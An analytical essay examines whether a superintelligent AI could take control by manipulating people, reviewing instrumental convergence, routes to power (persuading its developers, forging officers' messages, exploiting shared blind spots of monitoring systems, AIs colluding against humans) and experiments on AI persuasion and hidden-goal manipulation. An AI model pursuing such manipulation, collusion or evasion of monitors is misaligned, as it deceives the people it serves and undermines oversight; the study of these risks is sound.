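It is unclear how an AI would become so good at manipulating people, since feedback from dealing with them comes slowly. To give a model enough practice, a developer would have to hire huge numbers of people for it to talk to, or use other AIs as stand-ins. Humans have also been under evolutionary pressure to persuade one another for a very long time, but under hardly any to prove theorems, which suggests that AI will far surpass people at mathematics well before it does so at persuasion. However, companies with popular chatbots do have some feedback, in the form of records of many conversations in which users changed their minds, and AI has already out-persuaded expert humans in some experiments.

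Sceptics also mention prisoners, who have strong motives and years to work on their guards but rarely talk their way out. In one exception, two murderers escaped from a New York state prison in 2015 with tools that they had manipulated an employee into smuggling in. They still needed her to meet them outside with a car, but she lost her nerve and did not come. Within about three weeks, the police had killed one of the men and caught the other.

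No prisoner has ever been vastly cleverer than a prison's entire staff, so the comparison cannot rule out that a superintelligence would do better. It does suggest that guards' rules and colleagues protect a prison at least as much as their willpower does. The objections are weakest against the modest version of superpersuasion, in which an AI is only slightly more persuasive than people but reaches an enormous audience. However, such an AI could not count on persuading any particular person, which some plans would require.

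### Whether an AI would want control

LeCun disputes Premise 3, that the AI has a reason to seek control, because he thinks dominating others requires wanting to. The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his argument that the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He attributes the urge to evolution, saying that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expects developers to make AI like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

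Bostrom agrees with much of this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He warned against expecting human drives in a machine, whose only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

He combined this with a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The sand counter has no fear of death, but it has a reason to stay in existence, because it can then count more sand. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a later version that did not care about sand would not count it. Bostrom pointed out that people fill out tax returns to stay out of trouble, though hardly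 anyone has a "drive" to do so. An AI could likewise seek control because it is useful, so the absence of a drive to dominate would not make it safe.

Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and a system whose only goal is to answer the current question has little reason to preserve itself afterwards. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out how an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He found a tendency to preserve its present desires and keep its options open, but not the other tendencies Bostrom listed, and he considered this at best weak support for Bostrom's fears. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discussed the messiness of human motivation, among other difficulties. Few people consistently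 pursue a single final goal, and a model that learned from human text might be just as inconsistent.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For example, suppose an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Having control of the world would help the sand counter, but *trying* to get control might lead people to switch it off, which would make success less likely.

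Premise 3 therefore depends partly on whether an attempt to take power would work. An AI that is unlikely to succeed does best by being helpful, whatever it wants in the long run, so good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. A staff member who is waiting to take power can look the same for years as the loyal one LeCun describes. Stalin, for example, rose to power from an administrative post in his party.

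The disagreement is about whether developers can reliably choose an AI's goals. If they can, they can build the AI staff member LeCun describes, and it will have no reason to seek control that its employers would object to. LeCun's critics think nobody yet knows how to choose an AI's goals reliably. His separate argument, that other AIs would stop a bad one, concerns Premise 5.

### From winning arguments to holding power

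Hinton said that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently referring to the crowd that broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The attack is a better example of how manipulating people can fail to bring power over a society. Police cleared the building the same day, and Congress confirmed the election result that night. The crowd had come to support a sitting president with tens of millions of followers, and he still left office two weeks later.

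Institutions often require several people to approve a decision, which makes them harder to manipulate. Suppose a plan needs five officials to cooperate and an AI has an even chance of persuading each. If their decisions are independent, it has about a 3% chance of persuading all five. Even with a 90% chance for each, its chance of persuading all five is only about 59%. The AI's task is much easier when any one person will do. If twenty employees each know a password, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of getting it from each, it has about an 88% chance of getting the password.

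A modest advantage in persuasion is therefore most dangerous where security depends on everyone refusing. The calculation also assumes that the officials decide independently. If all five ask the same AI for advice, it may need to find only one argument that works.

Money is easier to get by talking, as fraud shows, but a very large fortune is hard to keep. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets than tolerate that. Wealth on this scale is mostly a set of records, which courts and banks can stop honouring. A few million dollars would attract much less attention and would be enough to hire people who never learned who was employing them.

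Anyone plotting to take control of an army has to convince each officer that the cause is good and that the others will join, and any officer can report the plot. An AI that could forge messages from all of them at once would have an advantage that earlier plotters lacked. Lenin and Hitler also needed a crisis. Lenin took power in the fourth year of a ruinous war, and Hitler became chancellor during the Depression, with the help of conservative politicians who thought they could control him. An AI could wait for a crisis too, and support several ambitious people until one succeeded. But the AI would then have to keep control of that person, who would command the army.

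A superintelligent AI may gain the most by persuading the staff of the company that built it. They talk to it before anyone else does, they control its weights and the computers it runs on, and many of them would like to believe that they have made something good. If the AI convinced a handful of executives that it was safe, it would not need 200,000 helpers, because the company could legally give it more computing power and access to millions of customers.

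Even then, an AI whose only means of control was manipulation would have to keep manipulating people. Hinton said a superintelligence might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations. As long as it needs them for that work, they can refuse to do it. Rasputin influenced the imperial couple but had no force of his own, and in December 1916 a few of the couple's relatives and supporters murdered him.

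## Theory: whether many different AIs would keep one another in check

An AI that tried to gain power by manipulating people would also have to deal with other AIs. An interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others built that goal into an AI. He answered that smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would lack if anyone could run a powerful model. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and still have police.

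He answers that no single AI will rule and that people are therefore safe. These two claims need separate arguments, because some objections to the second do not refute the first.

### The case for many AIs

The companies that build different AIs are rivals, so a company that caught a competitor's AI manipulating users would have a strong incentive to publish the evidence.

Different AIs would also work for different people. If an AI posed as a company's chief executive and asked the treasurer for an urgent transfer, it would have to fool both the treasurer and the treasurer's AI assistant, built by a different developer, that gains nothing from the transfer. The assistant wouldn't have to be as clever as the attacker, because it could ask the chief executive whether the request was real.

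Blocking someone's rise to power is usually easier than rising to power oneself. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rivals therefore have time to respond to a breakthrough. For example, physicists discovered uranium fission in 1938, but nobody had an atomic bomb until July 1945.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that a few companies controlling what everyone reads and hears is a much bigger danger than everything else. He told TIME that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta used to employ LeCun, similarly thinks the biggest risk from AI is that one entity will have too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But if Meta supplied most people's assistants, those assistants would be copies of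 one company's models.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer a more radical version of the reply in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They deny that intelligence grows by accumulating in one mind, and argue that earlier leaps came from new ways for many minds to work together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. The researchers, who all work with a team at Google, expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They want institutions in which AIs check other AIs. For instance, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program, and a court's AI might examine the government's.

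They also cite experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The written reasoning often resembled a debate between several points of view, and this accounted for some of the models' accuracy. But an internal debate is a weak check on a model's aims, since the same weights produce every side of it.

Intelligence that grows through cooperation does not necessarily leave power divided, either. An army is a society of specialists, and it can still seize a country. If one company ran a million cooperating agents, it would fit Evans and colleagues' account of intelligence, and it could also be the single dominant project that Bostrom asked about. Their proposal for institutions addresses this problem better than their theory of intelligence does, because it has the agents work for different parties, but governments would have to build those institutions first.

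### What the reply needs

Many AIs would protect people only if four conditions held. The AIs would have to be comparable in capability, or the strongest could disable the rest. They would have to fail independently, so that one catches what another misses. Their goals must not line up against people, and some capable systems would have to stay on people's side. Preventing a single AI from ruling requires only the first condition, together with rivals that use their capability to defend themselves.

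How well many AIs would keep one another in check depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose five systems screen messages for manipulation, and each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same attempt is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that half of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as a form of flattery that none of the developers thought to include in training. This cause is present in 5% of attempts, and all five systems miss every one of those. Their remaining misses almost never coincide, so about 1 attempt in 20 gets past all five. That is 5,000 times as many as before, although each system's miss rate hasn't changed.

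One system alone would miss 1 attempt in 10, so adding four more only halves the failures. Adding fifty more with the same weakness would hardly reduce them further.

These figures assume that people act on a single alarm. If the systems often raise false alarms, people will probably wait for several to agree. If people wait for three alarms out of five, even fully independent systems miss about 1 attempt in 120. With the shared cause, the figure is still about 1 in 20.

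A clever manipulator would do better than this by choosing its attempts. Once it found the weakness that the five systems share, it could exploit that weakness every time, and the systems would offer almost no protection. It could look for the weakness by practising on any one of them, which would be easiest if that system was an open-weight model it could run in private.

LeCun's plan for diversity might make such weaknesses more common. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he wants diverse assistants built on an open foundation model, a general model that others adapt. In a speech transcribed as *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he says most countries may lack the money or talent to build their own language model, and recommends open platforms as the way to get a wide variety of systems. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) announces a platform on which participants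 around the world would develop advanced models together while keeping local control.

Assistants made this way could differ in language, politics and manners and still fall for the same trick, because they inherited a weakness from their shared foundation. Newspapers with opposite politics can likewise print the same false story from a news agency. An open foundation has the advantage that many outsiders can look for its faults, but the manipulator can too.

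### Hotz and Yudkowsky on deals between AIs

In August 2023 the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz debated Yudkowsky. Hotz accepted that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but he saw no reason for AIs to unite against people. Humans fight wars with one another, so he expected AIs to fight one another too.

Yudkowsky compared people to planets, the AIs that might help them to moons, and other AIs to suns, which no number of planets and moons would outweigh. He thought sufficiently intelligent AIs would regard most fighting as a waste and agree on how to divide things up, leaving people out of the agreement.

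The two traced much of their disagreement to a standard problem in game theory, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs have agreed to overthrow people and share the gains, and each can keep the agreement or betray it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both betray it, each gets 1. If only one betrays it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each AI therefore scores more by betraying: 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the agreement, or 1 instead of 0 if the other betrays it. So both betray, and each gets 1 point instead of 3.

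Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could escape this trap. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, have shown that certain simple programs can do so if they can read each other's code. Such a program cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so it can't be tricked into cooperating with one that won't. Despite the apparent circularity, a result in logic called Löb's theorem allows two of these programs to find the proof, and then both cooperate.

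The day after the debate, Hotz (2023) wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he was 99% sure this was impossible for complex systems in the real world with limited time. He expects AIs to remain enormous collections of weights that nobody can fully understand, and he could not see how they would prove anything of the kind about one another. He added that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

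An AI could get around the last problem by appointing a short, readable program to negotiate for it. But something would still have to make the AI honour what the program agreed to, and the other side would need to know that the code it had read was the code being run. Hotz is probably right that AIs like today's could not prove their good faith to one another.

They may not have to, because cooperation is hardest in a single encounter between strangers. If the two AIs expect to deal with each other again, and each would stop cooperating for good after a betrayal, then an AI that betrays the other gains 2 extra points once but loses 2 points in every later round. With these payoffs, keeping the agreement is at least as good as betraying it if there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. Price-fixing cartels can work this way without any proofs, although members often cheat.

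A plot to overthrow people is less stable than a cartel in one respect, because a plotter who betrays the others at the moment of victory might leave them unable to retaliate. That moment resembles the last round of a repeated game, and it is where Hotz's prediction is most plausible. But if the plotters would still be evenly matched afterwards, they would have to keep dealing with one another and could still retaliate.

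If the AIs made a deal that left people out, people would not be safe, even though no single AI was in charge. The AIs would count as a single ruler only in a loose sense, if the deal bound them together so firmly that they met Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton.

If Hotz is right, people would not obviously be better off. An AI that breaks every agreement with other AIs would presumably break its agreements with people too, unless courts or governments were strong enough to enforce them. And AIs constantly at war would compete for the electricity, land and factories that people depend on.

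### Whether several powerful AIs would remain several

If the AIs cannot make deals, one of them may eliminate the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future the polarity problem. In their simplest model, two AIs both seek power, and one starts ahead. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. The leader wins if

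attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how long after the leader the follower begins its own takeoff. In one of their examples, which we can read in days, an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The follower's defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarcer resources made both preparations take half as long again, the defence would be ready on day 126 and the attack only on day 150, so both AIs would survive.

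The length of takeoff has no effect in this model, because a slower takeoff delays both AIs equally. It would help the follower only by changing something else, for example by giving human engineers time to fix the follower's security weaknesses in advance.

The results vary widely with the inputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate at least a 92% chance that only one AI remains for someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack to take days. If the lag is instead around 15 days, an attack takes around 30 days and a defence around 3 days, the chance is about 0.3%. We can't learn from the model which of these cases is closer to the truth, but we can use it to identify the quantities to estimate.

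Adding more AIs makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. The leader has to defeat every rival, it may not know that it is ahead, and a method that works against one system may fail against another with different weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that more projects would also make it harder to prevent dangerous AIs from being built, and that a single safety method might not work across very different systems.

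A leading AI that could not win with a single attack might still win gradually if its size helped it grow faster. This often happens in strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a player with more land can support more soldiers and use them to take more land. The strategy works well against the computer, but human opponents anticipate it and join forces against the leader. Rival AIs could do the same, since together they may be stronger than the leader.

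Coalitions of rivals have only sometimes stopped a powerful state from dominating the others. Napoleon beat most of the armies of Europe but eventually lost to a coalition. In ancient China, however, the state of Qin had six major rivals that repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin broke the alliances with separate deals and threats, and had conquered all six states by 221 BC.

A coalition needs members that keep their promises to one another. The reply therefore has a problem if it assumes both that AIs cannot cooperate, as Hotz does, and that a coalition of them will contain the leader. AIs that can make deals well enough to hold back the strongest might also be able to divide the world among themselves. This problem is not fatal, because stopping a common threat requires less trust than sharing the gains afterward. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria defeated Napoleon together, then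 came close to war over the spoils within a year.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs would avoid conflict by bargaining. Each would have reasons to bluff about its strength, and the leading AI could accept concessions and then attack anyway. They allow that the leading AI might keep its word if it gained enough from trade. Among the objections to the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check, only the objection that a single AI would remain directly refutes the claim that "no single AI will rule".

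Similar predictions have failed before. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in a world war, a world government or a collapse of the population, unless something unforeseen happened. Instead, the nuclear powers deterred one another for decades. Their missiles could reach the enemy in less than an hour, but neither superpower could count on destroying the other's ability to strike back. A balance between AIs might last for the same reason, but it would end if one of them invented a weapon that let it disarm everyone else.

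### Many rulers

In the winter of 1884–85, the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. They did not invite any African rulers. The powers had comparable armies and distrusted one another, but by the time they fought the First World War thirty years later, they had taken nearly the whole continent. Although no single country ruled Africa, the rivalry among the powers did not protect the people who lived there from conquest.

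Rivalry between stronger parties sometimes protects a weaker one. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other, although it had to give up territory to both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could similarly keep some influence as members of a coalition.

They support this with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If there are many AIs, about 10% of them will be people's allies, which the two philosophers think is probably better for people. They add that people could still die as "civilian casualties" if the AIs fought persistently.

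The comparison assumes that each AI turns out friendly or hostile independently of the others. If all the developers use the same flawed training method, there might be a 10% chance that every AI is friendly and a 90% chance that none is. The odds would then be the same as with a single AI.

Hotz expected people to matter for a long time because they have so much brainpower. He estimated that the world's brains together could do 80,000 times as much computing as its machines, so machine computing would have to double about 16 times to catch up. That would take about 65 years at his rate of one doubling every four years, but only 16 at one doubling a year. Yudkowsky objected in the debate that people are bad at combining their intelligence. No group of human players could beat the best chess program, however much they practised together.

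People could also lose control without any AI attacking them or planning to rule. Suppose one company waits for a manager to approve each decision, while its competitor lets an AI decide at once. If the AI's decisions are usually good, the competitor wins customers, and the first company has to do the same. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but after enough of these steps, people have little say in how the economy runs.

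Competition can also encourage manipulation. If users spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them, a company that won't build one may lose users to a competitor that will. LeCun's comparison with the press is less reassuring on this point, because New York had many competing newspapers in the 1890s, and the two biggest, owned by William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer, competed partly by printing exaggerated stories about the fighting in Cuba.

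The remaining condition is that some AIs stay on people's side. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises everyone a personal agent that works around the clock for its owner and understands the owner's goals and "everything you care about". Such an agent could be excellent at spotting attempts to manipulate its owner, but the same knowledge would make it very good at manipulating the owner, whether for its maker's purposes or its own. A worried owner could pay a different company for a second agent to watch the first, but would then have to give that agent access to the same private information.

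## Experiments: how well AI changes people's minds

A personal agent could manipulate its owner only if it were good at changing minds. According to Premise 2, one AI will become very good at this. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers can compare current systems with people who persuade for a living.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made this comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not quietly choose a more favourable analysis afterwards.

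### AI against expert persuaders

In three of the experiments, people rated a statement about British policy before and after a text conversation. Their partner, assigned at random, was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI served as the AI persuaders, with instructions to rely on information.

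The AI faced four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's advantage over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over four rounds to persuade strangers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy statements that everyone argued about, did about eight hours of paid research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations on the job.

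Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and none exceeded the AI's. The most persuasive person was a debater, whose effect of 9.9 percentage points was 4 points below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it when the AI made the case, compared with 24% to 34% when the various human groups did.

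The AI's effect of about 13 percentage points was roughly one and a half times that of the elite debaters and less than three times that of random laypeople. The AI was therefore superhuman at this task, but only in the modest sense of superpersuasion. More than half of its opponents still disagreed with it, or at least did not support it, when the conversation ended.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

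Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences in length and speed explained most of the AI's advantage. They tested this by trying to improve the debaters and by slowing down the AI.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims. However, their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 pp.

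In the same experiment, other people talked to an AI that had to keep its replies about as short as a debater's and wait about 92 seconds before each one. This AI did only about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −1.7 to +1.6.

The shorter messages cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40.

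This is good evidence that the AI won by saying more, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restrictions changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 extra claims, so they made only four or five per conversation even after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them, so the debaters must have made more persuasive claims or had some other strength.

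Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A defence against AI manipulation therefore can't rely on people noticing falsehoods. Another AI could check the claims for them, provided it was not wrong about the same things.

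Lying may not make a model more persuasive, though. In earlier experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the same experiments showed that models became less accurate when the researchers pushed them to be more persuasive, so a model can mislead people without being told to lie. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise.

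### Getting people to act

An AI that wanted power would need people to do things for it, and people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each person a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers' company had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

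Compared with the unrelated chat, the professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got people to donate 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

Talking to an AI can also make people more likely to sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a control group, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in one experiment and 19.7 points higher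 in the other.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, how much a conversation changed opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased signatures. In the second experiment, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model mix all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. The number of claims may therefore explain changes in opinions but not in actions.

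Most of the opinion changes came from people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. This matters for Premise 4, that manipulation is enough to get control, because an AI looking for helpers would not have to convert anyone if it could find people who already sympathised with some cause and persuade them to act. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs pennies, so neither result shows how many people would risk their job or break the law because a chatbot asked them to.

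### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments re-rated their policy statements, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

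People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not donate detectably more of it than those who had talked about something else.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and some people did not come back for it, but the AI's advantage over people remained after correcting for dropouts. If people had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, even this small effect probably would not have lasted so long. Much of the effect probably fades early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with about 14% of the AI's effect after ten months in the later experiments.

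How much the fading of persuasive effects protects people depends on what the AI is trying to get them to do. Getting a vote, a bank transfer or a password takes only a few minutes of agreement, and regretting it later doesn't undo it. Ruling a society takes lasting cooperation, so fading would be a much bigger obstacle. It is still unknown whether the effects of many conversations add up or people get tired of the AI and stop listening.

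### Bigger models and better training

According to the argument, an AI's skill at manipulation could grow suddenly, but the best evidence on how fast AI persuasion improves comes from models that are now old.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write short messages about American political issues. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Nearly 26,000 Americans took part, and one message moved their opinions by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as far as a message written by a person. A model ten times larger than the biggest ones tested would probably add less than 1 percentage point. The large models did better because they more reliably wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic, and extra size hardly helped once a model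 could do that.

A model has little opportunity to adapt to its reader in a single message, but much more in a conversation. In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Model size also mattered more in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model went with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing.

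If the trend continued, even very rapid growth in AI's general capability would produce comparatively slow growth in persuasion. If an intelligence explosion had the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten every month, persuasion would improve by about 1.6 percentage points a month, which is fast but leaves time to notice. The trend may not continue, because it describes models that talk to people much as a person would, and a superintelligence might find a different way to persuade them.

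Training produced larger gains in persuasiveness than size did. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that researchers believe are the same size. The newer one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, which is more than the trend predicts for a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company changed.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions before and after, to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies for each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for two open-weight models from Meta's Llama family, but by only about 0.6 points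 for the leading companies' models.

So developers can collect the feedback that an AI would need to practise persuasion, at least for opinions that people report on the spot. The method produced a modest gain from far fewer conversations than a popular chatbot has in a day. A company that systematically asked its users how their opinions had changed could make its AI much more persuasive. A better training method could also improve persuasion suddenly, even if bigger models do not.

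Such an improvement would not necessarily be limited to one leading project. This method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That result counts against Premise 1 in the case of persuasion, since a project with little money could catch up. But manipulation in general would still be a concern, because a great many people could then do it.

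In these experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. This gives little support to the popular fear of an AI that finds the perfect argument for each listener, which should have gained much more. However, the information came from a questionnaire, which holds far less than a personal assistant would know after two years of private conversations, so the result does not rule out tailoring based on that much information.

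When the researchers combined the most effective model, instructions and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) warns that studies of earlier models often cannot show how persuasive the leading ones are. The 2026 contest with human experts partly fills this gap. It found an average AI effect of about 13 percentage points, close to the 11.8 points that the newer GPT-4o achieved in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the issues differed and ChatGPT-4o was again among the models, but it gives no sign of a large increase in persuasiveness over that year.

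### Manipulation in the laboratory

In most of these conversations, the AI argued with factual claims of uneven quality. Someone who changes their mind after reading 37 claims, most of them true, has not obviously been manipulated. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to test manipulation itself in nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

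People considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds, or a choice between two fictional health supplements. About a third of them read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. Another third discussed the subject with an AI that had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side, but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest discussed it with an AI that also had a hidden goal, but was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

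The table gives the share of people who switched to the side the cards or the AI favoured, among those who started on the other side. The percentages come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the AI used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, but the extra manipulation made hardly any difference to how many people switched sides. The small differences between the two AI columns for policy and investment could be chance. Health was the only topic where the AI clearly won over more people with the explicit instructions, and without them it did no better there than the cards.

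Some people also acted on what they had heard. After the investment conversations, 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative AI staked extra bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% of those who had talked to the AI with only a hidden goal and 52% of those who had read the cards.

A smaller trial had a similar result. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports on 233 people who made decisions with the help of an AI. When the AI had a hidden aim, people's preferences shifted towards harmful options. Giving the AI established manipulation strategies as well did not increase the harm.

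Together, these experiments suggest that hiding the goal may be enough to manipulate people. An adviser who secretly works for one side can do most of the harm while sounding reasonable, and someone who watches for threats and guilt trips will miss him. But neither result shows how much the hiding itself contributes. Akbulut and colleagues did not test an AI that openly argued for one side, so some of the hidden-goal AI's advantage over the cards may come from its ability to answer questions.

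Akbulut and colleagues' count of manipulative replies is uncertain too, because another AI did the counting. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. They also found that people were less likely to go along with an AI in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Perhaps these appeals put people off, or perhaps the AI used them when people were already resisting.

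Deceiving people about facts is another form of manipulation, and it should get harder as people get to know the deceiver. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts. People answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them, one after another, with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

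People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong kept persuading people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In a separate comparison with feedback, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% to 65%).

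The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% of them right, when guessing would have given 50%, so the people who talked to the AI had little knowledge of their own to rely on. People also have little to rely on in many real decisions. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a pension may not learn for twenty years whether it was good, and a voter may never learn what the other candidate would have done.

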